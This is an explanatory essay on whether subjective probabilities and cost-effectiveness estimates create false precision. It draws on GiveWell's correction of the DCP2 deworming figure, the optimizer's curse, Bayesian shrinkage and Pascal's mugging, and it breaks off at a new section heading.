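# Do quantitative estimates and subjective probabilities produce false precision in decisions?

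## What false precision is, and what kind of number a subjective probability is

False precision is stating a quantity more finely, or with more confidence, than the evidence supports. A person who paces out a field and reports its length as 83.72 metres commits it, because pacing isn't accurate to the centimetre. A tape measure would settle that case, but the disputed cases involve quantities nobody can measure directly, such as how much good a charity does per dollar, how likely a war is next year, or how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction. People who have to act on such questions often estimate a number anyway and use it in their decision.

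Objectors include charity analysts such as GiveWell, whose 2011 post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* criticised donors who justify their giving by fully explicit formulas. Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that a claim informs us about the world only if some observation could refute it, distrust probabilities that nothing could refute. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe, particularly p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Defenders include many forecasters, Bayesians (who treat probability as a measure of belief and revise it as evidence comes in) and many effective altruists (who try to find out where a given sum of money or effort does the most good). Scott Alexander's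 blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, is a typical reply. Some defenders take the worry seriously. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who studies forecasting, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", though in geopolitical forecasting she found that words and coarse scales did more harm.

### Precision, accuracy and calibration

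Suppose one forecaster gives a 23% chance that a certain government falls this year, and a colleague gives 20%.

A forecaster's precision depends on how finely they divide the probability scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this by counting bins. A person who uses every whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 bins. The probability phrases in the guidelines for US intelligence analysts make seven, and low, moderate and high confidence make three. Verbs such as "we assess" make only two, because a reader learns little more from them than that the analyst thinks the claim is likely to be true. Suppose one forecaster works in single percentage points and says 23%, while a colleague says 20%. If the colleague only ever answers in tens, the 20% is a coarser statement. If the colleague also works in single percentage points, the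 two forecasts are equally precise and the forecasters disagree.

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens, and one event is very little evidence of it. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the government falls, the forecast of 23% scores 0.593 and the colleague's 20% scores 0.640. If it survives, the scores are 0.053 and 0.040, so the colleague does better. Over many such questions in which the event happens 23% of the time, the colleague does better on 77% of them, but the forecaster who says 23% has the better average score, 0.1771 compared with 0.1780.

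Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one takes all the times a forecaster said 23% and counts how often the event happened. If the events are independent, it takes seven or eight hundred forecasts to distinguish 23% from 20%, because of chance variation. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one is also perfectly calibrated, and is far more accurate.

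### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The meaning of a figure like 23% depends on what a probability is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out several accounts, two of which matter most here.

On the simplest frequency account, a probability is the proportion of cases in a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases, that had the feature in question. The number depends on facts that anyone can count, but it can take only certain values. For a class of 13 past governments, it must be a multiple of one thirteenth. If three of the 13 fell, the frequency is 23%; one more or one fewer would have made it 31% or 15%. Even a careful count can therefore produce a falsely precise figure, if someone treats 23% as ruling out 20%. The account also has trouble with single cases, because a coin tossed exactly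 once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is.

The rival account treats a probability as a degree of belief, also called a credence or subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. The classic way to define this number is through betting. Your degree of belief that the government will fall is 23% if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 23 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it falls. (Strictly, the stakes have to be in units of value, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.) If you would sell a bet on the fall for 23 cents and a bet on survival for 70 cents, someone can buy both for 93 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens, so you are certain to lose 7 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The usual argument is that a rational person's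 degrees of belief obey the rules of probability because following those rules prevents this kind of loss.

Consistency of that sort is a weak requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can meet it and still be nearly certain of absurdities. It also can't support a charge of false precision. If a person really would trade at 23.4 cents, then 23.4% correctly reports that person's belief, and the belief breaks no rule. The charge needs a further standard, and one candidate is calibration. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that if a person takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, their degree of belief that the next one is unwholesome should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Another candidate comes from objective Bayesians, who hold that a person's evidence largely fixes what degree of belief is rational.

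A single figure can also be more precise than the belief it describes. Many people would buy a bet that pays $1 if a government falls at 15 cents, sell it at 30, and do neither at prices in between. If they report a probability of 23%, they are giving roughly the midpoint of that range. The encyclopedia mentions such gaps as a sign that a probability is imprecise, and some formal theories therefore replace the single number with an interval or a set of probabilities.

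### Reference classes, risk and uncertainty

Frequencies can constrain a belief only once somebody has chosen what to count. The encyclopedia's example is its author's own chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The share who reach 80 presumably differs from one class to the next, so it is unclear which share is his chance. A narrower class contains people more like him but fewer of them, so its share can be measured less finely.

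Choosing a reference class is even harder for events that seem to have no precedent. Cosmos Institute sees no principled way to decide whether extinction caused by AI should be classed with new technologies that went wrong or with catastrophes that befell whole species. Others deny that unprecedented events form a special category, since every event is unique in some way and whether it has a precedent depends on how one defines the class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) contrast this view with that of sceptics such as John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes.

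The economist Frank Knight gave this dispute its standard vocabulary in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not, usually because the case is too nearly unique to belong to any group. The chapter before this definition gives examples. One can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting past fires. Losses become predictable once enough cases are pooled, so a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting just adds the loss to costs. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no formula and no useful table of similar factories. He makes an estimate, then judges how far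 to trust it.

Knight observed that this second judgement takes the form of a fraction, exactly like a probability, and he thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective chance of being right. Critics of made-up percentages often cite him for that reason, and Cosmos Institute says he held that risk and uncertainty differ in kind. He did call the theoretical difference very important. But he also said that one shades gradually into the other, that almost every case has some basis for comparison, and that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated decision, so both sides of the present argument can find support in his work.

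His two judgements, the estimate and the trust it deserves, bear on the part of the definition of false precision that concerns confidence. Astral Codex Ten gives the probability of heads as 50% for a fair coin, for a coin you suspect is biased without knowing towards which side, and for an unknown process whose results a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. Your knowledge is nearly complete in the first case and almost nil in the last. On that view this is not a problem, because 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much thought or evidence lies behind it can ask. This works well in conversation but less well for a figure in a spreadsheet or a headline, whose readers have nobody to ask and may assume that the 50% for the unknown process is as well founded as the 50% for the fair coin.

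### Expected value

Probabilities enter decisions mostly through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can pay for a medical trial that will save 500 lives if it succeeds and none if it fails. At a 20% chance of success, the expected value is 0.20 × 500 + 0.80 × 0, or 100 lives. At 23%, it is 115.

Whether those three percentage points matter depends on what else the money could do. If the foundation could instead save 110 lives for certain, the trial is the better choice, by this measure, only if its chance of success exceeds 22%. The forecaster who says 23% and the colleague who says 20% then recommend different grants. If the alternative would save only 60 lives, the threshold drops to 12%, and both recommend the trial. An unsupported digit can do damage only if it moves the estimate across such a threshold,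 or if the result is so large that it decides the question by itself. Critics of AI forecasts worry about the second case. One chance in 1,000 and one in 100,000 are both "very unlikely" in ordinary speech, but multiplying them by eight billion lives gives eight million and 80,000.

### What the charge claims

People who complain of false precision usually run together several claims that call for different evidence.

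One claim is that a figure has more digits than the evidence behind it supports. When the outcomes of forecasts become known, researchers can test this by rounding the forecasts and checking whether they become less accurate, as Friedman and colleagues did. They quote a leading textbook of intelligence studies in which Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". With enough forecasts, researchers can answer that question empirically. For a charity's cost per life saved, there may be no outcome to compare with the estimate, so an analyst has to ask instead how much the estimate would change if the guesses behind it changed.

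Another claim is that people give a number more credence than they would give the same judgement in words. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it used phrases because precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Only studies of readers can test this claim. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, remarked that researchers had rarely tested such claims rigorously, and set out to do so with national security professionals. The claim about digits can be true in a case where the claim about trust is false, and the reverse. An analyst may print three unwarranted decimal places without misleading anyone, and a reader may still mistake a well-founded 70% for a promise.

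The remaining claim is that people who use the numbers make worse decisions than they would have made with a realistic alternative. This is the claim that matters for action, because if it is false, superfluous digits are mostly a fault of style. It is also the hardest to test, partly because it is hard to establish what a realistic alternative would be. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to him that it had "a fair chance", and he took the phrase to mean that the odds were good. The 30% was a guess, but the phrase used in its place hid the chiefs' doubts from Kennedy. One episode cannot show that numbers improve decisions in general, and Kennedy might have gone ahead even if he had been told 30%. It does show that a fair comparison has to include the misunderstandings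 that can arise when people use words instead of numbers.

Institutions can do without a headline probability and still avoid vague words. Cosmos Institute would have them fund a range of approaches, start with cheap, reversible steps, and set thresholds for observable harm. Testing whether numbers lead to worse decisions than this approach would require many comparable decisions, some made with figures and some without, followed long enough for luck to even out. A sound bet with a 20% chance of winning still loses four times in five, so the result of a single decision is weak evidence about the method behind it. Foundations and governments seldom face the same choice often enough to build such a record, and for a risk like human extinction there can be no record at all.

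## How a cost-effectiveness model turns guesses into one figure

Funders rarely see enough outcomes to judge an estimate by its results, so they have to judge it by its method. A cost-effectiveness estimate is a calculation of how much good a sum of money does. In global health, the result is usually in dollars per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so a programme that costs $100 per DALY prevents the loss of one healthy year for every $100 it spends.

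In 2006 the Disease Control Priorities Project, a joint venture of the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other bodies, published the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a guide to which health programmes achieve most for their cost. It put the cost of treating soil-transmitted helminths, intestinal worms picked up from contaminated soil, at $3.41 per DALY. Only hygiene promotion ranked higher. On DCP2's figures, a dollar of deworming bought as much health as $34 of family planning. Five years later GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate, corrected five errors and got $326.43 per DALY. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) gives enough of the numbers to follow both the original and the corrected calculations.

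### From cases to dollars

*Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness* describes the method in four steps. An analyst estimates how many people have each symptom of infection, then what fraction of them the drug cures. The analyst then assigns each symptom a duration and a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Multiplying these numbers for each symptom and adding the results gives the DALYs prevented, and dividing the cost by that total gives the cost per DALY.

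For Latin America, the DCP2 spreadsheet listed 208,530 treated children aged 5 to 14, 45,060 of them (22%) with cognitive impairment from ascariasis (infection with the large roundworm). It gave this impairment a weight of 0.463 and assumed that one dose of the drug removed it for exactly a year, after which children could catch worms again. If the drug cures every case, the benefit is 45,060 × 1 × 0.463, or about 20,900 DALYs. At DCP2's cost of 22.5 cents per child, treatment costs about $46,900, or roughly $2.25 per DALY for this symptom in this region. The published figure of $3.41 also included other regions and symptoms, but nearly all of the benefit came from cognitive impairment due to ascariasis.

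GiveWell's analysts found that hard to believe. A weight of 0.463 is not far below the 0.6 for blindness. If 22% of the region's 110 million children of that age were so badly affected, ascariasis would cause 11.2 million DALYs a year among them. The official figure was 31,000 for those children and 915,000 for the whole world.

The prevalence was wrong in two ways. The spreadsheet's author had taken it from a poorly labelled table, whose figure of 4,506 per 100,000 counted children at risk of cognitive impairment. Only about 5% of them had it, so treating them all as cases overstated the prevalence by a factor of 20. The rate also applied to children aged 5 to 14, so it meant 45,060 at risk per million children of that age. The spreadsheet treated the 45,060 as coming from only 208,530 children, the number of that age in a general population of a million, which overstated the prevalence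 by a further factor of about five. The correct figure from the table was 2,253 cases per million children in that age group.

The severity was also wrong, because someone had swapped two disability weights in the official tables, the one for cognitive impairment from ascariasis and the one for an intestine blocked by worms. The correct weight for the impairment was 0.024. With all three corrections, treating a million children prevents about 54 DALYs from this symptom for $225,000, or roughly $4,200 per DALY.

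The overall estimate rose much less than that, to $515 with these three errors fixed, because other symptoms now accounted for more of the benefit. The remaining two errors concerned whipworm: another pair of swapped weights, and a severe symptom that the spreadsheet's author had entered as lasting a twentieth of a year when the source implied a full year. Correcting those made deworming look more cost-effective and lowered the figure to $326.43.

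Rounding $3.41 to "about $3" would have misled readers just as badly. The cents in the corrected figure, $326.43, are no more justified, since GiveWell itself thought that estimate was too unfavorable to deworming. Its analysts got $138.28 when they included effects that last a lifetime, and a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, separately calculated $82.54.

### Five years without a check

The DCP2 chapter on worms had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts on these infections. An article in *The Lancet* cited its deworming estimates, as did the most-cited paper in the journal *International Health* and a report by REACH, a consortium of organisations working against child hunger. Charity evaluators also relied on them, including Giving What We Can, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy and GiveWell.

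GiveWell started checking the figure partly because it seemed too good given what staff knew about the treatment, and partly because another study had put the cost at $280 per DALY. Staff wrote to six scholars over several months. Sinick, working from references that the chapter's authors had suggested, calculated a far higher cost than the chapter had published. The scholars then sent the spreadsheet, but those involved disagreed about what the table's numbers meant. An author of the unpublished paper that the table came from settled the matter. Colin Mathers, an author of the official disability weights, confirmed the swap and said that he and his colleagues had already corrected it in WHO's spreadsheets.

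Defenders of explicit estimates can count this in their favour, since GiveWell could find the errors only because somebody had written the calculation down. If 18 experts had simply called deworming an excellent use of money, nobody could have worked out that they were wrong by a factor of 96. Commenting on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) warned against concluding that cost-effectiveness estimates in general deserve less trust. He argued that if simple checks could improve them so much, funders should pay for more of this research.

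I think that defence holds for estimates whose workings are public.

People who cited DCP2's $3.41 could not see the 45,060 or the 0.463 behind it, and according to GiveWell, the errors would have stayed hidden if the scholars had been less willing to help. Meanwhile, the $3.41 put deworming second in a league table, which a vague phrase could hardly have done.

Publishing the calculations did help people find errors faster. In its first email to the spreadsheet's author, GiveWell had caught only four of the five errors, and it had made substantial mistakes about long-term effects. It then posted its spreadsheets, and a little over a year later Barry reported another error in the DCP2 sheet and a formula error in one of GiveWell's that changed the result by about 10%. Other researchers were slower to share their calculations. The 2015 systematic review *Cost and cost-effectiveness of soil-transmitted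 helminth treatment programmes* covered 17 studies and found that their methods and key assumptions were often unclear, particularly for costs per DALY.

It is harder to say how much the episode should count against DCP2's other estimates. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher who commented on GiveWell's post, was 90% confident that simple computational errors had not put another highly rated estimate off by a factor of 100, and 70% confident that they had not put it off by a factor of 10. He thought the estimates were therefore reliable enough to keep using. A GiveWell analyst replied that more than 97% of DCP2's estimates lay within a factor of 100 of their mean, and 69% within a factor of 10. Because Beckstead had put numbers on his guesses, the analyst could show him what they implied: the programmes in the book could all be equally cost-effective, with mistakes producing all the differences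 between their estimates.

### How uncertainty grows in a product

Even without blunders, a model that multiplies uncertain inputs gives a result less certain than any of them. Suppose six inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. If all six were off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. That is very unlikely when the errors are independent, because some inputs will be too high and others too low.

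Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent errors add. If six independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, the standard deviation of the sum of their logarithms is √6, or about 2.45, times that of one. The product is therefore typically uncertain by a factor of 2 to the power of 2.45, or about 5.5. Dividing by an uncertain cost adds as much uncertainty as multiplying by an equally uncertain benefit.

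An estimate of $100 per DALY built this way has a two-thirds chance of being within $18 and $550. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 95% range runs from roughly $3 to $3,000. Two equally good programmes, assessed separately by such models, would come out at least tenfold apart about one time in three. (Products of probabilities, which some forecasters use for AI catastrophe, raise the same problem.)

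The calculation assumes that the six errors are independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the typical factor would rise from 5.5 to 24, because the errors would offset one another less often. Inputs can share an error, as they did in DCP2, where the fivefold misreading affected every symptom of all three kinds of worm and the twentyfold one affected cognitive impairment from all three. Separate mistakes about each symptom might have partly cancelled in the total, but a mistake that multiplies every term by five also multiplies the total by five.

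A shared error can also cancel out if it affects both the cost and the benefit. If the DCP2 spreadsheet had used the same number of children for both, a wrong headcount would not have changed the ratio. The fivefold error arose because the spreadsheet used cases for a million children but costs for 208,530.

Inputs can also interact so that the effects of changing them separately don't add up to the effect of changing them together. *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (McGuire, Plant and Dupret, 2022) proposed four changes to GiveWell's model of anti-malaria bed nets. Made one at a time, the changes cut the estimated cost-effectiveness by 10%, 17%, 14% and 16%. Those cuts add up to 57%, but making all four changes together cut the estimate by 29%.

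Stating a range for each input does not reliably prevent false precision, because the ranges may be too narrow. Barry compared two sources on annual deaths from malaria. WHO's 95% interval was 537,000 to 907,000, and the one in a *Lancet* study was 929,000 to 1,685,000. The intervals do not overlap, so at least one of them was falsely precise. Ranges would not have corrected the $3.41 figure either, because nobody who believed that 45,060 children were impaired would have chosen a range wide enough to include the correct number, about 470.

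### Errors of structure

A model can have sound inputs and still combine them wrongly or leave something out. DCP2's analysts chose to count only the short-term effects of worms, which accounts for most of the gap between $326.43 and $138.28. In the comments on GiveWell's post, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky listed further simplifications. The calculation gave each region equal weight whatever its population, ignored the drug's side effects, and did not allow for a large campaign going less smoothly than the few small studies that supplied its key figures.

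Analysts often test a model with probabilistic sensitivity analysis, running it many times with inputs drawn from ranges to see how much the result varies. This test can't detect a missing term, because every run uses the same formula.

GiveWell's own later model of deworming had a structural assumption of this kind. By then GiveWell valued deworming mainly for its effect on treated children's later income. The evidence came from a trial in Kenya, whose researchers surveyed participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. GiveWell pooled the surveys and estimated that deworming raised income by about 11.5%. It thought this was implausibly large and cut it by 87%, to about 1.4%. It then assumed that the gain began eight years after treatment and lasted 40 years without shrinking.

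In *Deworming and decay* (2022), McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness, disputed the last step. The measured gain was smaller in each successive survey, and they calculated that it fell by about 12% a year, which would leave less than a tenth of it after 20 years. They estimated that this decay cut the total benefit by 60%, enough to drop nearly all the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended below its bar for funding, which was ten times the cost-effectiveness of giving poor people cash. The size of the cut depended on how they discounted future benefits. The 60% came from comparing a decaying gain with no discount to GiveWell's constant gain with a discount of 4% a year. Discounting both made the cut about 70%, and discounting neither made it 80%.

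Varying the inputs would not have exposed the problem, because the model would still have kept the gain constant for as long as it lasted, even if an analyst had replaced the 40 years with 30 or 50 or changed the initial gain. Barry, who had worked through the spreadsheets behind an earlier version, doubted that an iron roof bought with a cash transfer would pay off for 40 years and preferred 25, but he kept the 40 years for deworming.

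GiveWell's senior researcher Alex Cohen replied that the data gave some evidence of decline and that GiveWell had paid it too little attention. But he thought the critics' cut was much too large. They had started from the average gain over the three surveys and reduced it from there, but a declining effect must start above its average. Using the first survey alone would have doubled the starting value. The estimates were also so imprecise that the apparent decline could be chance. Finally, GiveWell's 87% cut was a Bayesian adjustment, which pulled the estimate towards what GiveWell had expected beforehand, so a smaller measured gain would need a smaller adjustment.

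Cohen expected to lower the estimate by 10% to 30%, which would have moved $2 million to $8 million of the $55 million that GiveWell had directed to deworming since 2019. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 for the criticism. In February 2023, McGuire added a note to the original post accepting that the higher starting value was reasonable and made the reduction much smaller.

GiveWell cut its estimate of deworming's lifetime benefit by 10%. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen applied the Bayesian adjustment to each survey separately, which turned a steep decline into a gentle one, from a gain of 1.6% after 10 years to 1.3% after 20. With that decline, the lifetime benefit was 19% lower than under the old assumption of a constant gain. He then gave the two assumptions equal weight.

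He called the choice of 50% highly subjective. The expectation of a constant gain rested on a quick review of ten studies of other childhood interventions and conditions. Three suggested declining effects, two suggested growing effects and five were mixed. He also treated the three surveys as independent, though he said this seemed wrong because they followed the same children. The critics and GiveWell estimated reductions ranging from 10% to 80% using the same survey data. I trust the 10% more than the 60%, because the point about the starting value is sound and the critics conceded it, but most of the remaining difference comes from judgement.

 

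The change hardly affected GiveWell's overall view of deworming. Miranda Kaplan, of its communications staff, said the main conclusion was still that deworming was, in some places, among the most cost-effective programmes GiveWell knew of, but less certain than its top charities. The change mattered more for programmes near the funding bar. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024), which explains a grant to one deworming organisation, estimated that a programme in Pakistan was exactly ten times as cost-effective as giving cash, and warned that modest changes to the model could push it below the bar.

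GiveWell's model of bed nets also attributed 34% of their benefit to children's later income, and assumed that this gain lasted in the same way as the one from deworming. McGuire and colleagues estimated that allowing for decay would lower the cost-effectiveness of bed nets by 3.4% to 10.2%, which is 34% of the 10% to 30% reduction Cohen had first expected for deworming. Because the error affected both programmes, comparing them would have revealed only part of it.

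A different structural assumption may have distorted the estimates more. GiveWell modeled worms as returning to their original level wherever treatment stopped. In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from 32.3% to 5.8% after years of treatment, yet in April 2023 GiveWell still estimated that deworming there was about 35 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. If infections stayed at the lower level without further treatment, and the benefit shrank in proportion, the estimate would fall to roughly 6 times, well below GiveWell's funding bar. In 2024, GiveWell called the assumption a flaw and stopped relying on the model for places with a long history of treatment. It approved a final year of funding for Kenya, noting that there was too little evidence on how far worms rebound to quantify the benefit of continuing (GiveWell, 2025).

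GiveWell has since begun to publish ranges. Its *Lookback* (2025) reassesses about $10 million in grants that helped Indian states reach more children on national deworming days. The best guess is that the grants were 8 times as cost-effective as giving cash, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 2 and 16. The range reflects uncertainty about how many children the states would have reached without help. The analysts did not revisit the estimate of how much deworming raises lifetime income, so the range understates the full uncertainty about these grants.

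## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Funders use cost-effectiveness estimates mainly to choose between programmes, and choosing itself introduces error. The programme with the highest estimate will usually do less good than estimated, even if the analysts were all unbiased and made no clerical errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

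Suppose two programmes would each save 100 lives. An analyst estimates them separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 lives too high or 10 too low, so each is right on average. If a funder picks the programme with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 90 only when both are too low, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it will be 110. The funder therefore expects to save 105 lives on average, but the chosen programme saves 100.

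The same thing happens when errors follow a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for programmes of equal worth. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest of four by 1.03, and the highest of ten by 1.54. If each programme really saves 100 lives and the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate averages 117 lives with three programmes and 131 with ten.

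Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers programmes of unequal worth. The chosen programme's estimate is at least as high as the best programme's, because the funder picks the highest estimate. Its true value is no higher than the best programme's. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best programme. When estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best programme, so the chosen programme's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

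Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because luck alone then decides which one gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options spaced evenly apart. With gaps of one standard deviation, the funder picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. With gaps of three standard deviations, the funder picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. The original paper gave the 0.54 figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed it out.

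The disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share the same errors. If the two estimates in the first example always erred in the same direction, the funder would see 110 half the time and 90 the other half, and would be right on average. An assumption that inflates the estimates for deworming and bed nets equally doesn't favor either one.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision bad. This is true of all the examples so far. If every estimate is equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, and the funder only needs to expect less from it. The overestimate can still lead to a bad decision if the funder compares that option with a fixed threshold or with something whose value is well known.

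### When some estimates are less reliable than others

Picking the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator ranking 30 imaginary programmes. Their true effects followed a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. At first, all the estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25%, and the programme with that estimate was actually the best one slightly more than half the time.

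titotal then made 15 of the programmes "speculative". They were no better or worse on average than the others, but their estimates had errors four times as large. An evaluator who took the highest estimate now chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative half altogether would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

On average in this set-up, the speculative programme with the highest estimate appears to save about 390 lives but actually saves about 80. The grounded programme with the highest estimate appears to save about 195 and saves about 155. Larger errors raise the top estimate and make it less reliable.

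Leaving out the numbers would not avoid the curse. titotal points out that an evaluator who ranks programmes by gut feeling is still ranking uncertain judgements, and probably less accurate ones. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winner of any comparison, whether the evaluator wrote "390 lives" or "extremely promising". With written numbers, the evaluator can at least try to calculate a correction.

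### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky proposed such a correction in GiveWell's 2011 post, although he didn't name the optimizer's curse. He was criticizing donors who calculate an expected value from rough guesses and act on the result. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you took the guess literally, you would leave the child and keep the $1,000 for research. Karnofsky also worried about incentives. If donors look only at the size of an estimate, a charity gains nothing by publishing details that might lower it.

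His remedy was a Bayesian adjustment, which moves an estimate towards what one expected beforehand (the prior), and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. He illustrated it with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers by their reviews and, at the time, added ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's total. A beer with three real reviews of 5 stars would score 3.97, while one with 200 real reviews averaging 4.5 would score 4.46. The second beer ranks higher because many more reviews support its score.

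Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky used standard deviations instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *V*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

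Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *V* is the estimate and *t* is the standard deviation of its error. Karnofsky's charts used a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If *t* is also 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight and the adjusted value is 5. If *t* is 10, the estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight and the adjusted value is 0.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.1.

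In titotal's simulation, the same formula multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this adjustment, the evaluator chose a grounded programme 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two kinds in 75% of runs. When titotal applied the formula to 30 grounded programmes, the top estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

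Karnofsky thought that donors who adjusted an optimistic estimate by deducting a fixed share usually deducted far too little. He quoted Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, who in 2010 assessed the charity Deworm the World by assuming that it wasted all but the 74% of its budget spent on certain core programmes. That raised the cost from $3.4 to $4.6 per DALY, which still looked excellent. But the $3.4 figure came from DCP2 and was too low by a factor of nearly 100, so deducting a quarter corrected very little of the error.

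### Pascal's mugging

The same formula gives an answer to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic unless you pay $10. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Karnofsky had met many people who made a similar argument for charities that try to prevent human extinction, saying the stakes were so high that these charities would be the best choice at any imaginable probability of success.

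He supposed that life experience gives you a prior for the value of your actions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth *X*, on evidence so thin that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so the error has a standard deviation of about *X*. The formula then gives (*X*/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²), which simplifies to *X*/(*X*² + 1).

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of a million about one millionth. Beyond 1, the more the stranger claims, the less the claim is worth. Someone who instead assumes that the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless would still value a claim of a million at 100, so in Karnofsky's view a discount that sounds very cautious can still be much too small.

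His result depends on the thin tails of the bell curve, which make extreme values very rare. A prior of this shape all but rules out true values above 10 before anyone looks at the evidence, since fewer than one action in 10²³ has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of AI, raised a related objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He thought the prior and the estimate in the charts could not both be right. When the error is 1, an estimate of 10 should turn up less than once in a trillion times, so a sensible person would question the assumptions instead of settling on 5. Another commenter took the charts as artificial examples, meant only to show how the adjustment works.

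Distributions with fatter tails can reverse the result. Karnofsky noted that the formula can also be applied to logarithms, which suits quantities that vary by factors of ten. Suppose a typical action is worth 1, actions commonly differ from that by a factor of 10, and the estimate is commonly wrong by a factor of 100. In powers of ten, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 2, so the estimate gets a weight of one fifth. A claim of a million (10⁶) shrinks to 10^1.2, or about 16, and a claim of a trillion shrinks to about 250. These are medians. The expected values are higher, but they also rise as the claim grows. Although both claims shrink drastically, the mugger now gains by claiming more.

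Even here, larger claims would stop raising the expected value if the error grew fast enough with the size of the claim. The answer to the mugger therefore depends on two judgements that the formula doesn't provide: how rare extreme values are, and how much less reliable an estimate becomes as it gets larger.

The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who thinks the probability is substantial. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should argue from a small probability of a large impact. He argued for spending on AI safety because he thought the probability was large, so the disagreement is about evidence.

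### Haber's critique of GiveWell

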